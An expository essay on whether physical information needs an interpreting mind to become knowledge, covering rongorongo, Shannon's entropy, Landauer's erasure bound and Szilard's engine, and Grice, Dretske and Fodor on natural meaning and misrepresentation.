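# Physical information and knowledge: does knowing require an interpreting mind?

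## What do "information", "knowledge" and "interpretation" mean here?

Physical information is a difference in the state of a physical thing, or a correlation between physical things, described without any mention of meaning. Tree rings are the usual example, since their number matches the tree's age whether or not anybody counts them. It is much less clear whether anything is known, or whether the rings even mean anything, before somebody counts them. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have worked on different parts of this problem, and much of the disagreement arises because they often use the word "information" for different things.

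Writing that nobody can read helps to distinguish these senses. Rongorongo is a script of small pictorial signs from Rapa Nui (Easter Island). It survives on twenty-seven wooden objects, none of them still on the island (Ferrara, Tassoni and colleagues, 2024, *The invention of writing on Rapa Nui (Easter Island)*). The islanders stopped making the tablets in the late 1860s, after Peruvian slave raids. Early visitors heard that only the ruling families and priests had ever been able to read them, and that these people had been taken in the raids or had died in the epidemics that followed. Nobody has deciphered the script.

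Researchers can still learn a lot from the tablets without reading the signs. Ferrara and colleagues radiocarbon-dated four of them and estimated that the tree used for one tablet came down between 1493 and 1509, some two centuries before Europeans reached the island. The carving could be much later, since timber was scarce and the islanders reused it. On another tablet, some of the signs sit inside a damaged hollow, so the carver must have made them after the damage. Such evidence is natural information, in which one state of affairs indicates another because of a lawful or reliable link, as smoke indicates fire.

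About 15,000 legible signs survive, and anyone can copy them or count how often each one follows another. But the link between the signs and whatever they stood for has been lost, and it seems to have depended on people and their habits of use. Scholars have connected one passage with a lunar calendar, though they cannot read even that. Whether the meaning itself is gone, or only everybody's access to it, is disputed.

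A recent episode with another script suggests that studying the marks closely isn't enough to settle how to read them, at least for short texts. The Indus civilization left seals about 4,000 years old in what is now Pakistan and northwest India, with inscriptions of typically five signs in a language nobody has identified. In November 2026 Siva Raj, a data scientist, announced a reading of nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions, made with the AI assistant Claude. According to National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026), the method was to decide what a sign depicts (a fish, say), look up the matching word in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and see which language gave the most plausible names. Tamil did best. Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, then ran Japanese through the same code and found that the same seal could be read in Japanese too. The carver may well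 have meant something definite, but we can't tell what from five signs and such a flexible procedure.

### Shannon's measure

The idea that information can be measured owes most to Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon addressed the engineering problem of reproducing at one point a message that someone has selected at another. In the second paragraph, he grants that messages often have meaning, but says "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." The important fact for the engineer is that the message is one of a set of possible messages, because the equipment has to work for all of them.

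The measure therefore starts from the number of possibilities and takes its logarithm. If there are M equally likely messages, choosing one of them produces log₂ M bits. A relay with two stable positions can store one bit; a teletype with 32 symbols sends five bits with each. Where the possibilities are not equally likely, one takes an average weighted by their probabilities p, and Shannon calls the result entropy:

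H = −Σ p log₂ p

In Shannon's example, a source produces the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely letters. A code that sends 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D achieves this saving, using an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter. The calculation is the same whether the letters are military orders or doodles. The mathematician Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, concluded that a message heavy with meaning and one that is pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information. He also warned that the engineering theory may still matter to questions about meaning, even if engineers can ignore meaning.

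Shannon's measure depends on which possibilities and probabilities one starts from. He points out that a machine that prints the digits of π has an entropy of zero, because its output is fixed in advance and a second machine at the receiving end could compute the same digits. But an engineer may find that impractical, ignore the rule behind the digits and treat them as random, so that each digit counts as about 3.32 bits. Krzanowski (2020), in *Does purely physical information have meaning?*, asks whether probability belongs to information at all, or only reflects how little we can see of the phenomena.

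Entropy concerns one thing at a time. Mutual information concerns two: it is the number of bits by which learning the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose that a door is open half the time, and that a sensor reports its state correctly 90% of the time, whichever state it is in. (MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, uses the same set-up for a bad disk drive that flips one bit in ten.)

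Before anyone looks at the sensor, open and closed are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the door is 1 bit. Now the sensor reads "open". The probability that the door is open rises to 0.9, and a probability of 0.1 remains that it is closed. If the reading is "closed", the two figures change places. Either way the uncertainty that remains is

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

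and the reading has removed the rest:

1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53 bits

The figure is only 0.53, even though the sensor is right nine times in ten, because nobody knows which readings are wrong. Shannon gives the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line transmits 919 bits of information a second, not the 990 that one gets by subtracting the errors. A sensor that is right only half the time carries no information, since flipping a coin would do as well.

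This calculation doesn't measure what the reading means. Replacing the sensor's two labels with a red and a green light doesn't change the mutual information. If we instead swap the labels, so that the sensor shows "closed" whenever it used to show "open" and vice versa, it is wrong 90% of the time, but the mutual information is still 0.53 bits. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish correct reports from mistaken ones. It is also symmetric, so the door's state carries as much information about the reading as the reading carries about the door. People take the reading to be about the door, not the reverse, but the measure doesn't capture that direction.

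### Meaning and aboutness

Semantic information is information that is about something, or that matters to a system, as opposed to bare correlation. Theories define it differently. Among the definitions collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information*, Luciano Floridi's requires data that are well-formed, meaningful and true. J. Michael Dunn's takes information to be what remains of knowledge after one removes belief, justification and truth, so information can be false. Everyday usage doesn't settle which definition is right, because most people would accept that someone who gets the information that the bridge is closed thereby knows that it is closed, but they would also say that secret services spread false information.

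Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality". A belief about the bridge has intentionality, and so does a sentence about it. The word has no special connection with intending to do something. The label "open" on the sensor is about the door only because the makers printed it there and people use it that way. This is derived intentionality, which a thing has because of how people use it. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has by itself. Human thoughts are the most popular candidate, since it seems that derived intentionality must ultimately come from something that has original intentionality. Much of the dispute is over what that source is and whether it has to be a mind.

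Any account of meaning must also allow for misrepresentation, which is representing something as true when it is not. If the sensor reads "open" and the door is shut, the reading is false. Smoke from a stage machine doesn't indicate a fire, but it isn't false. A theory that builds meaning out of reliable indication has to explain how a representation can be false, which is hard to do.

The syntax of a set of symbols is their form and the rules for handling them, and their semantics is what they mean. In a study of the Indus seals, Raj proposes that each has an opener, a middle, a count and a closer. This is mostly a claim about syntax, and it could be right even if all the proposed translations are wrong. Shannon gives examples of English words strung together at random, with each word following the last about as often as it does in real text. One string contains the phrase "frontal attack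 on an English writer". Nobody meant anything by the phrase, but an English reader understands it because the words already had meanings when the random procedure put them together.

### Knowledge and interpreters

"Knowledge" here mostly means knowledge that something is so, which philosophers call propositional knowledge. It requires at least a true belief whose truth isn't a matter of luck. If the sensor has jammed on "open" and the door happens to be open, a guard watching the display has a true belief, and perhaps even a good reason for it, but doesn't know that the door is open. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier. It is less clear whether the guard knows when the sensor is working, because it is still wrong one time in ten, and epistemologists disagree about how reliable a source has to be to give knowledge. The figure of 0.53 bits doesn't settle this, because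 it is an average over many readings and the question is whether the guard knows on a particular evening.

Know-how is the ability to do something, such as riding a bicycle, and it can exist without knowledge that something is so. Eugène Eyraud, the lay missionary who first reported the rongorongo tablets in 1864, thought that the islanders still drew the characters out of habit, without looking for a meaning in them. If he was right, they had kept the skill of making the signs after losing the knowledge of what the signs stood for. The distinction matters because some of what people readily call knowledge in animals, plants or machines looks more like know-how, which may require less of a mind, or none.

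An interpreter is whatever takes a physical state to stand for something. The guard is an interpreter. But suppose the sensor's wire runs to a motor that pushes the door shut whenever the reading is "open". Most people would say that the motor just turns when current flows, without taking the reading to stand for an open door. The answer gets less obvious as we replace the motor with a bacterium, a bee or a dog. The definition doesn't mention minds, because requiring an interpreter to have one would assume an answer to the question under debate.

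### Three claims that usually travel together

The thought that information is physical but knowledge takes an interpreting mind sounds like one opinion. It contains at least three:

- Information exists in physical things without minds.
- This information, or the physical state that supposedly carries it, has no meaning by itself.
- Knowledge needs a mind that interprets.

A person can hold any one of these claims and reject the other two. Someone might think that information exists without minds, that the rings of an eighty-year-old tree mean eighty years whether or not anyone reads them, and that a physical system knows things if its states track its surroundings well enough, without any interpretation. Someone else might accept only that physical states have no meaning by themselves. They could think that information is a description observers give of the world, so there is none without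 observers, and that knowledge consists in doing things successfully, which a plant could manage without an interpreter. Those two opinions are an odd combination, but they don't contradict each other. A third person might accept only that knowledge needs an interpreting mind. They could think that smoke means fire without anyone interpreting it, that information is the reduction of somebody's uncertainty, so there is none where nobody is uncertain, and that knowing requires belief, which only an interpreting mind can have.

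The independence of these claims matters because support for one is often treated as support for another. The door calculation shows that a measure of correlation doesn't measure meaning. It doesn't show that the correlated states have no meaning, just as a postal scale's failure to measure a letter's meaning doesn't show that the letter has none. Even if physical states mean nothing by themselves, the conclusion that knowledge needs a mind requires a further premise, that only a mind could supply the meaning.

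### Four answers

Four positions come up again and again:

- Information is physical but knowledge needs a mind: Krzanowski comes close to this in holding that physical information exists whether or not anyone senses it, while a cognitive agent creates its meaning.
- Information and computation depend on an observer as well, much as a banknote's value depends on the people who accept it: the philosopher John Searle held that "computation is in the eye of the beholder", a remark quoted in Krzanowski's *What Is Physical Information?* (2020), and Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, calls computation a "mapmaker-dependent description".
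- Information and knowledge can both be explained physically, with no interpreter there beforehand: the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build knowledge out of information that exists in the world before anyone reads it, and the physicist Carlo Rovelli derives meaning from physical correlation together with Darwinian evolution.
- Knowledge can exist with no knower at all: the philosopher Karl Popper thought this of the contents of books and theories, and the physicist David Deutsch extends it to the adaptations that genes encode.

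## In what sense is information physical?

The physicist Rolf Landauer wrote that information is "always tied to a physical representation" (quoted in Maroney and Timpson, 2017, *How is there a Physics of Information?*). The representation can be an engraving on a stone tablet, a hole in a punched card, an electric charge or a mark on paper. In this form the claim is hard to dispute, since nobody has stored a message without a physical medium. The rongorongo signs, for example, will last only as long as the wood that carries them or copies of them. The claim interests physicists because it implies that the laws of physics limit what anyone can do with information.

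In 1961, Landauer identified a minimum amount of energy that a computer must turn into heat when it discards information. He concluded that computing doesn't require a minimum at every step. *Information is physical* (Landauer, 1991) recounts that such a requirement had seemed obvious to many in the early years of digital computing.

### The cost of erasing a bit

Suppose a box contains a single gas molecule and a partition divides the box in half. If the molecule is on the left, the box stores a 0, and if it is on the right, a 1. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule on the left, wherever it was before. The same procedure has to work in both cases, because a machine that first checked where the molecule was would hold a record of the result, and that record would need erasing too.

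The entropy of a physical system depends on the number W of microscopic arrangements that it could be in:

S = k ln W

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If w arrangements put the molecule on the left and another w put it on the right, then W is 2w before the erasure and w afterwards. The memory's entropy therefore changes by

k ln w − k ln 2w = −k ln 2

The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total entropy to fall, at least on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain Q/T in entropy when they absorb an amount of heat Q. So Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or

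Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a gigabyte at this rate would take about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. Present computers use about a billion times the minimum, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025), so the bound accounts for little of the heat that laptops produce.

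The calculation depends on the number of states, not on what 0 and 1 stand for. Erasing the bit takes the same energy whether it records a vote or was set by a coin flip.

### Getting work out of a record

The link also runs the other way. In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard imagined an engine that uses one molecule and one bit. It has the same box, in contact with surroundings at temperature T, and goes through four steps:

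1. An operator slides a partition into the middle of the box, trapping the molecule on one side.
2. The operator finds out which side the molecule is on.
3. The operator attaches a weight so that the partition will lift it by moving towards the empty side.
4. The molecule keeps hitting the partition and pushes it to the end of the box, while heat flows in from the surroundings. The molecule then has the whole box again, and the cycle can restart.

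A single molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V. The work it does is the integral of this pressure from half the box's volume to all of it:

∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

This equals the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Without the second step, the engine would yield no work on average, because the weight would be on the wrong side half the time.

An operator whose sensor is right only 90% of the time, like the door sensor described earlier, can still extract part of the work. The best policy is to stop the partition when the side the sensor indicated takes up nine tenths of the box. The engine gains kT ln 1.8 when the sensor is right and loses kT ln 5 when it is wrong, so the average in units of kT is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 ≈ 0.37. That is 0.53 times ln 2, which matches the sensor's mutual information of 0.53 bits. A sensor with its labels swapped would yield the same work if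 the operator attached the weight on the other side. The operator doesn't have to understand anything, because a mechanism that attached the weight according to the sensor's state would also extract the same work.

*A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) explains that the engine appears to break the second law because it turns heat from its surroundings entirely into work. Szilard accepted that entropy must rise somewhere in the cycle but didn't specify where. The physicist Léon Brillouin later attributed the rise to acquiring the information. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's, argued in 1982 that measurement can in principle be done without increasing entropy, and that the rise occurs when the engine erases the record of the last measurement to make room for the next. On this account, each cycle produces kT ln 2 of work, and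 the erasure then uses at least as much.

### Tests of the bound

The heat from erasing one bit is so small that the first experimental test came only in 2012. Bérut and colleagues stored the bit in the position of a microscopic particle in liquid. Optical tweezers (focused laser light) gave the particle two neighbouring resting places, called a double well, which served as 0 and 1. In 2014, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer used a feedback trap, which imitates such wells by tracking a particle and continually adjusting the force on it. In 2016, Hong and colleagues used nanomagnets, which store a bit in the direction of their magnetization. According to *Information Is Not Physical* (Mishra, 2026), the heat in all three experiments approached kT ln 2, about 0.69 kT, as the erasure became slower.

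Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, use a tiny cantilever, a springy strip that swings about 1,090 times a second. Heat alone makes its tip jitter by about a nanometre. An electrode pulls on the strip, and a feedback loop sets the voltage so that the tip behaves as if it had two wells to rest in. To erase the bit stored in the tip's position, they merge the wells, so that the tip wanders between the two positions, and then separate them with a high barrier that keeps the tip on the chosen side.

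Earlier, the group had reached the bound, with an uncertainty of 1%, by taking roughly a fifth of a second for the erasure. Faster erasure takes more work, and the extra work is inversely proportional to the time allowed. According to the group's fit to its simulations, an erasure that lasts twenty swings of the cantilever, or 18 milliseconds, should take about 0.9 kT. If the erasure takes less than about two milliseconds, the cantilever warms up because it can't pass its heat to the air in time. The minimum work then rises from 0.69 kT towards kT, plus the work needed to move the tip quickly.

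Lairez (2025), in *Disentangling Brillouin's Negentropy Law of Information and Landauer's Law on Data Erasure*, is unconvinced by such tests. The experimenters all followed Landauer's procedure, which first lets the memory spread over both states and then squeezes it into one, and the second law already sets the minimum heat for that procedure. Landauer's new claim was that no other procedure can release less heat. Running the standard procedure cannot establish this, and Lairez cites published counterexamples. The logical point seems right. The measurements are good evidence that thermodynamics still holds for a one-bit memory, but the generality of the bound has to rest on the argument from the second law.

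### Does the heat show that information is physical?

That argument counted 2w arrangements before the erasure, but the molecule was on one particular side all along, held there by the partition. Norton (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, thinks that work on Landauer's principle has confused two kinds of probability here. A molecule in an undivided box wanders between the halves, and thermodynamic entropy describes that kind of wandering. A molecule used as a memory must stay on one side, or the memory would be useless. When we say that the memory is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, we are describing our own uncertainty.

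Norton accepts that the standard procedure creates entropy, but he attributes it to thermalization, in which the molecule starts to wander once the partition is gone. He argues that this depends on the device and not on what anyone knows. A procedure that begins by pulling out the partition releases the full kT ln 2 of heat even if we are 90% sure that the memory holds a 0. Shannon's formula gives 0.47 bits in that case, which would suggest less than half as much heat.

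Norton considers thermal fluctuations a more serious problem. These are the random jolts that can undo any step on a molecular scale. To make a step stick, one has to create entropy of

ΔS = k ln (W₂/W₁)

where W₂ is the probability that the step is complete and W₁ the probability that the system has slipped back. For odds of 95 to 5 this is k ln 19, about 2.9k, which is more than four times the k ln 2 in Landauer's bound. Measuring has this cost just as erasing does, so Bennett's free measurement isn't available. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold published a proof of Landauer's principle in 2024 that he presented as taking fluctuations into account, but Norton says that the neglect persists there too.

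Norton and the philosopher John Earman had earlier posed the general problem as a dilemma. If we assume that the second law applies to Szilard's operator, it follows that the operator must create entropy somewhere, and talk of information adds nothing. If we don't assume it, we need a new principle connecting information with heat, and independent reasons to believe it. The resemblance between Shannon's formula and the formula for thermodynamic entropy is not such a reason. In *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, Norton compares the shared expression to the variance, which also measures how spread out a distribution is and appears in many subjects without connecting them.

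Lairez rejects Landauer's principle for nearly the opposite reason. Lairez takes entropy to be an observer's uncertainty about a system, which makes information essential to thermodynamics, but argues that Landauer was wrong to treat information as an object. Unlike a bit of data, information isn't an object in a particular place, as copying shows. If we copy a bit and erase the original, no information is lost. If we then erase the copy, the information is lost, although the second erasure may be physically just like the first.

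A defender of Landauer can answer part of this. While the copy survives, a machine could consult it and reset the original to 0 by a process suited to the original's value, which in principle needn't dissipate kT ln 2 of heat. The last copy can't be reset this way. But a defender who says this concedes that the difference lies in what else exists, so we can't find the information by inspecting a single bit. In a similar example from Maroney and Timpson, somebody encrypts data and keeps the key elsewhere. The information then seems to be only in the correlation between the encrypted data and the key, and destroying either one loses it.

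Mishra accepts the bound on erasure but rejects the idea that information is a substance. In the ideal case, erasing a bit takes energy but storing it doesn't, which would be strange if the bit were a form of energy. Mishra takes information to be the structure of the alternatives that a physical system could have realized. Erasing a bit takes energy because it closes off one of two possibilities. Something can have physical consequences without being a substance. Mishra gives the example of shadows, which few physicists consider substances.

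This fits the derivation of the bound well, since the derivation only counts alternatives. It leaves open which differences count as alternatives. In the box, the partition separates 0 from 1, and the many arrangements on the left all count as the same 0. The marks on a rongorongo tablet also have many small differences between them, and the carvers' practice apparently determined which of those differences made a different sign.

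### Can grammar settle it?

Timpson, a philosopher of physics at Oxford, thinks the slogan "information is physical" is confused. The everyday word "information" is an abstract noun that comes from the verb "to inform", much as "truth" comes from "true", and to inform people is to bring them to know something. Shannon's technical term doesn't come from that verb, but Timpson argues that it is abstract too. When a source sends a string of letters, the marks or voltages are tokens, and the piece of information is the type, the sequence that many tokens can share. Types have no location, so in Timpson's view the slogan "simply involves a category mistake".

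In *Deflating the deflationary view of information*, Lombardi, Fortin and López (2015) reply that communication in Shannon's sense doesn't require tokens of the same type at the source and the destination. The source might be a die and the destination a panel of lights, as long as the lights identify the throw. They also object to using grammar rather than physics to decide what is physical. Energy began as a way to describe how much work a mechanical system could do, and later became one of the basic quantities of physics. Information might be undergoing a similar change. Meanwhile, they accept several interpretations of the same mathematics, some about knowledge and some about physical signals.

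The comparison with energy is a fair reason not to settle the question by analysing the noun "information". But it shows only that information could become a basic physical quantity. If Norton is right that physicists can describe everything in the erasure experiments without referring to information, those experiments don't show that it has become one.

Maroney and Timpson propose that it is the tasks embodied agents carry out that require physical resources, such as storing something so that someone can read it later. If the code is lost for good, they say, we can no longer meaningfully describe the data as stored. By that standard, the rongorongo tablets, which no one can now read, may store nothing, even though the marks remain.

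### Information with and without meaning

Some authors avoid this result by distinguishing two kinds of information. Krzanowski (2020), in *Why can information not be defined as being purely epistemic?*, calls them ontological and epistemic. Ontological information is physical information, which he identifies with the structure or organization of things. Epistemic information is about something and for someone, and it arises when an agent interprets such a structure. On this view, the tablets would have kept all their physical information but lost their epistemic information, at least until somebody deciphers them.

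Krzanowski gives reasons for keeping both the physical and the epistemic concepts of information. Physicists and cosmologists already use a notion of information that involves no reader, and theories of meaningful information have to start from some signal or data. But interpretation adds features that the physical structure doesn't have, so even a complete description of the structure would leave something out. He therefore thinks that epistemic information emerges from physical information and can't be reduced to it.

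*A Concise Account of Information as Meaning Ascribed to Symbols* (2023) treats information as a compound of a physical symbol and a nonphysical meaning, so a symbol alone isn't information. On this account, the meaning is in a conscious, knowledgeable mind, which ascribes it to the symbol. The argument is that different languages use different words for the same thing, so symbols are arbitrary and the meaning can't be in the word itself.

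In both accounts, meaning comes from the reader, but they disagree about whether a tree's rings are information before anyone counts them. For Krzanowski, the rings are already information, though without meaning. In *A Concise Account*, they can't be information until a mind gives them a meaning. The accounts also disagree about what meaning is. *A Concise Account* treats it as nonphysical. Krzanowski rejects Rovelli's attempt to find meaning in physical correlation, but allows that consciousness may ultimately be biological.

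They differ about the reader too. Krzanowski says that meaning requires a conscious agent, but adds that the term may include animals or artificial systems, and he mentions cells and viruses among the systems that might send or receive information. If a virus counts as such an agent, it isn't clear what "conscious" adds to the definition.

Neither argument establishes that meaning needs a mind. Krzanowski reasons that physical information exists independently of minds and so has no meaning of its own, but this follows only if meaning depends on minds, which is the point in dispute. The argument from arbitrariness fits words better than tree rings. English speakers could have used another word for "tree", but nobody chose the correspondence between eighty rings and eighty years. Even for words, arbitrariness doesn't show that meaning is nonphysical, since the side of the road people drive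 on is also arbitrary and no one concludes from this that traffic is partly nonphysical.

Thermodynamics doesn't show which of these views is right. Any record must have some physical form, presumably including the records in a brain, and physics limits how fast and with how little energy anyone can write, keep or erase it. But erasing a bit releases the same heat whether the bit was a true record, a false one or the result of a coin flip. Someone who measured the heat could conclude that a memory had been reset, but not that it had ever been about anything.

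## Can one thing carry information about another before anyone reads it?

Even if we can't tell from heat what a memory was about, aboutness could still be physical if it consists in how the state of one thing depends on the state of another. In ordinary language, people already treat some dependence of this kind as meaning. In *Meaning*, the philosopher Grice (1957) compares "Those spots mean measles" with "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full."

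If a patient's spots meant measles, the patient had measles. But three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rang them by mistake and it isn't. We can also ask what the conductor meant by the rings, but not what anyone meant by the spots. Grice calls the spots' kind of meaning natural and the rings' kind nonnatural.

Grice explains nonnatural meaning through intentions. To mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend it to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognize that very intention. Suppose someone shows Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y being too familiar with Mrs. X. Grice denies that the photograph has nonnatural meaning, because it would make Mr. X suspicious even if he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene is different, because its effect depends on whether Mr. X thinks the artist is trying to inform him or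 just doodling.

Nonnatural meaning therefore requires minds by definition, but natural meaning seems not to. If the tree's rings have meaning, it is natural meaning.

### Dretske's definition

Dretske tries to build knowledge out of information, starting with an exact account of natural meaning. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) calls information "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured." Many cognitive scientists thought instead that minds impose information on meaningless events. Dretske objects that this reverses the order, because a theory of the mind has to explain the ability to interpret.

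Shannon's measure couldn't do this job alone, since it gives averages over many signals. One can average the amounts of information in the news of a grandmother's stroke and the news of a daughter's wedding, but there is no average of the two pieces of news. Dretske wanted the content of a single signal. His definition says that a signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F, given r and k) = 1, but P(s is F, given k alone) < 1

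where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. For a stump with eighty rings, r is the ring count, s is the tree and F is "lived for eighty years". Leave k empty for now. Without the rings, the tree could have been many ages, so the second condition holds. If trees of this kind always add exactly one ring a year, the first condition holds too, and the rings carry the information that the tree lived for eighty years. They do so whether or not anyone ever finds the stump.

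The link between the two things has to be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the temperature of another room that happens to be equally warm, because it would show the same reading even if the other room were cold.

A signal usually carries many pieces of information. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing the button, then the sound also carries the information that somebody is pressing the button. Dretske calls this the xerox principle, because a perfect copy of a copy loses no information.

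The principle is one of his reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. Suppose that 0.9 were enough. If the sound made it 0.91 probable that the bell was ringing, and the ringing made it 0.91 probable that someone was at the button, the sound might make it only about 0.83 probable (0.91 × 0.91) that someone was at the button. Each link would meet the threshold, but the whole chain would not. A signal could also carry the information that a ball is red and the information that it is large without carrying the information that it is red and large.

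Another reason has to do with knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red just from knowing what was in the bag. Dretske sees no reason to say you have the information that it is red, either.

This is a strict standard. The door sensor that is right nine times in ten supplies 0.53 bits on average, but no reading from it ever carries the information that the door is open. Even tree rings can fail the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that a tree may not add a ring in an especially bad season. If this happened in one year out of a thousand, a tree with eighty rings would have roughly a 92% chance of being exactly eighty years old, so its rings would carry only the information that it is at least eighty.

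### Is there a knower hidden in the definition?

The letter k stands for what a receiver knows, which seems like a problem in a definition meant to help explain knowledge. The information a signal carries does depend on k. A forester who knows that loggers felled a tree in 1990 can learn from its eighty rings that it began growing around 1910. The same rings don't carry that information for a hiker who doesn't know when the tree was felled. Grice noticed something similar in everyday speech, where we can say that a patient's spots meant nothing to us but meant measles to the doctor.

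Dretske calls k a minor concession to how people talk, and says we can eliminate it by applying the definition repeatedly. In his chess example, you already know that your opponent's own pieces occupy all but two of the squares the opponent's knight could have reached. The news that the knight isn't on one of those two then carries the information that it is on the other. But you learned the positions of those pieces from earlier signals, and the definition applies to those signals too. In the forester's case, the earlier signal might be an entry in a logbook. If we keep going back, we should arrive at signals that carry information without any prior knowledge.

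Human learning may never start from such a clean beginning, but Dretske's claim that information exists without knowers doesn't require it to, because we can leave k empty, as we did with the stump. The reply therefore seems to work as far as k is concerned.

Keeping observers out of the probabilities is harder. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objects that the requirement of certainty fits only an idealized world. Physicists who count particles expect even a good detector to miss some and to raise some false alarms, and physicists have routinely reported measurement error since the nineteenth century. Dretske says that an attendant who consults a pressure gauge knows the pressure in the boiler, but Suppes thinks the attendant could know the reading at most. Suppes isn't troubled by the 0.91s either, because he thinks information decays as people copy it and everybody allows for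 that.

Dretske responds that any measure of reliability holds some conditions fixed. The spring in a gauge could weaken, or a prankster could tamper with the wiring. If engineers counted every such possibility as noise, they would have to conclude that no instrument ever delivers information, just as no refrigerator is ever empty if molecules count as contents. Dretske calls these fixed conditions "channel conditions" and gives variations in them a probability of zero.

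This deals with broken springs better than with Suppes's detectors, which miss particles while working normally. Dretske also admits that what we treat as fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. He thinks that our concept of knowledge contains the same element, which is a fair answer if the aim is to analyse knowledge, but less satisfying for anyone who wants information to be independent of observers. The eighty rings carry the information that the tree is eighty if we treat normal weather as a channel condition, but not if we count bad seasons among the possibilities. The rings depend on the years in the same way in both cases, with or without an observer. But somebody's standard for what to ignore may determine whether this dependence amounts to the information that the tree is eighty.

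### Knowledge as belief that information causes

Dretske defines knowledge that s is F as a belief that s is F caused or sustained by the information that s is F. He limits the definition to perceptual knowledge of things that could have been otherwise, so it doesn't cover mathematics.

Information causes something when the features of a signal that carry the information cause it. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. If that pattern makes you believe that your friend has arrived, you know it, but if any knock would have convinced you, and somebody else could have been at the door, you don't know it, even though you are right. A knock causes your belief in both cases, but only in the first does the pattern cause it. The same knocks may frighten a fly, but the information doesn't, since any loud knocking would have frightened it.

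This account makes several old problems easier. The guard whose sensor has jammed on "open" doesn't know that the door is open, because a jammed sensor carries no information about the door. The holder of one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets doesn't know before the draw that the ticket will lose, however likely that is. A frog or a dog can know things without being able to give reasons for them. Dretske wanted to allow for this, and pointed out that people don't need reasons either when they can see that there is wine left in the bottle.

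On Dretske's account, a signal already has content before the knower interprets it, and the knower's belief depends on that content. This reverses the usual order of explanation, in which the knower gives the signal its meaning. Dretske finds a trace of intentionality even in thermometers. A signal can carry the information that a ball is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic, even if all the balls around happen to be plastic, just as someone can believe the first without believing the second.

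But this definition of knowledge relies on belief, and a belief is already about something. If only an interpreting mind can have beliefs, knowledge still requires such a mind. Dretske therefore has to explain belief in terms of information, and he acknowledges two obstacles. First, any signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen, since water always does, yet many people have believed the first without believing the second. Second, beliefs can be false, whereas on his definition nothing carries the information that s is F unless s is F.

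### How could a signal ever be wrong?

Suppose an animal's brain enters a certain state when the animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. If a state means whatever reliably causes it, this one means "horse or cow" and is correct every time, although we would like to say that it means "horse" and that the animal makes a mistake on dark nights. Dretske's definition gives the same result, because the state makes it certain only that there is a horse or a cow. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and its best-known formulation is in a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. A blow to the head or a dose of LSD might also produce the state, and nobody wants these to be part of what it means.

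Dretske's first answer relies on learning. He compares brain states with the symbols on a map. A patch of blue ink means water because the mapmaker uses blue to carry information about water, even if a particular patch is in the wrong place. Brain states don't get such a function by convention, but Dretske thinks they can get one through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things and corrects the child's guesses until the child has an internal state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the state has occurred without the information it developed to carry, and the child has a false belief.

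He handles the oxygen problem similarly. Every sample of water in the lessons contained oxygen, but the child hasn't learned to respond to oxygen. We can check by showing the child some rust, which also contains oxygen.

Fodor raised two objections. First, there is no clear point at which learning stops and use begins, since children go on using words both rightly and wrongly for a long time. Second, if the lessons were about horses, a cow appearing on a dark night during the last lesson would have produced the same state in the child, so the child could equally be said to have learned "horse or cow". Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the mistake. But the teacher could do so only by already having the concept of a horse, so the meaning would still come from a mind. Explanations of error by function are meant to avoid this problem by replacing the teacher with natural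 selection or some other history without a teacher.

Fodor's own solution does without a learning period. It says that a state means "horse" if three things are true:

- It is a law that horses cause the state.
- Anything else that causes the state does so only because horses do, and not the other way round.
- This dependence holds at each moment and isn't just a matter of which link came first.

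The second condition, asymmetric dependence, is that mistaken responses depend on correct ones but not the reverse. Cows set off the state only because they look like horses on dark nights, so if horses stopped setting it off, cows would stop too. But if cows stopped, perhaps because the animal's night vision improved, horses would still set it off. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but nobody thinks that salivation means "food" in the way a thought does.

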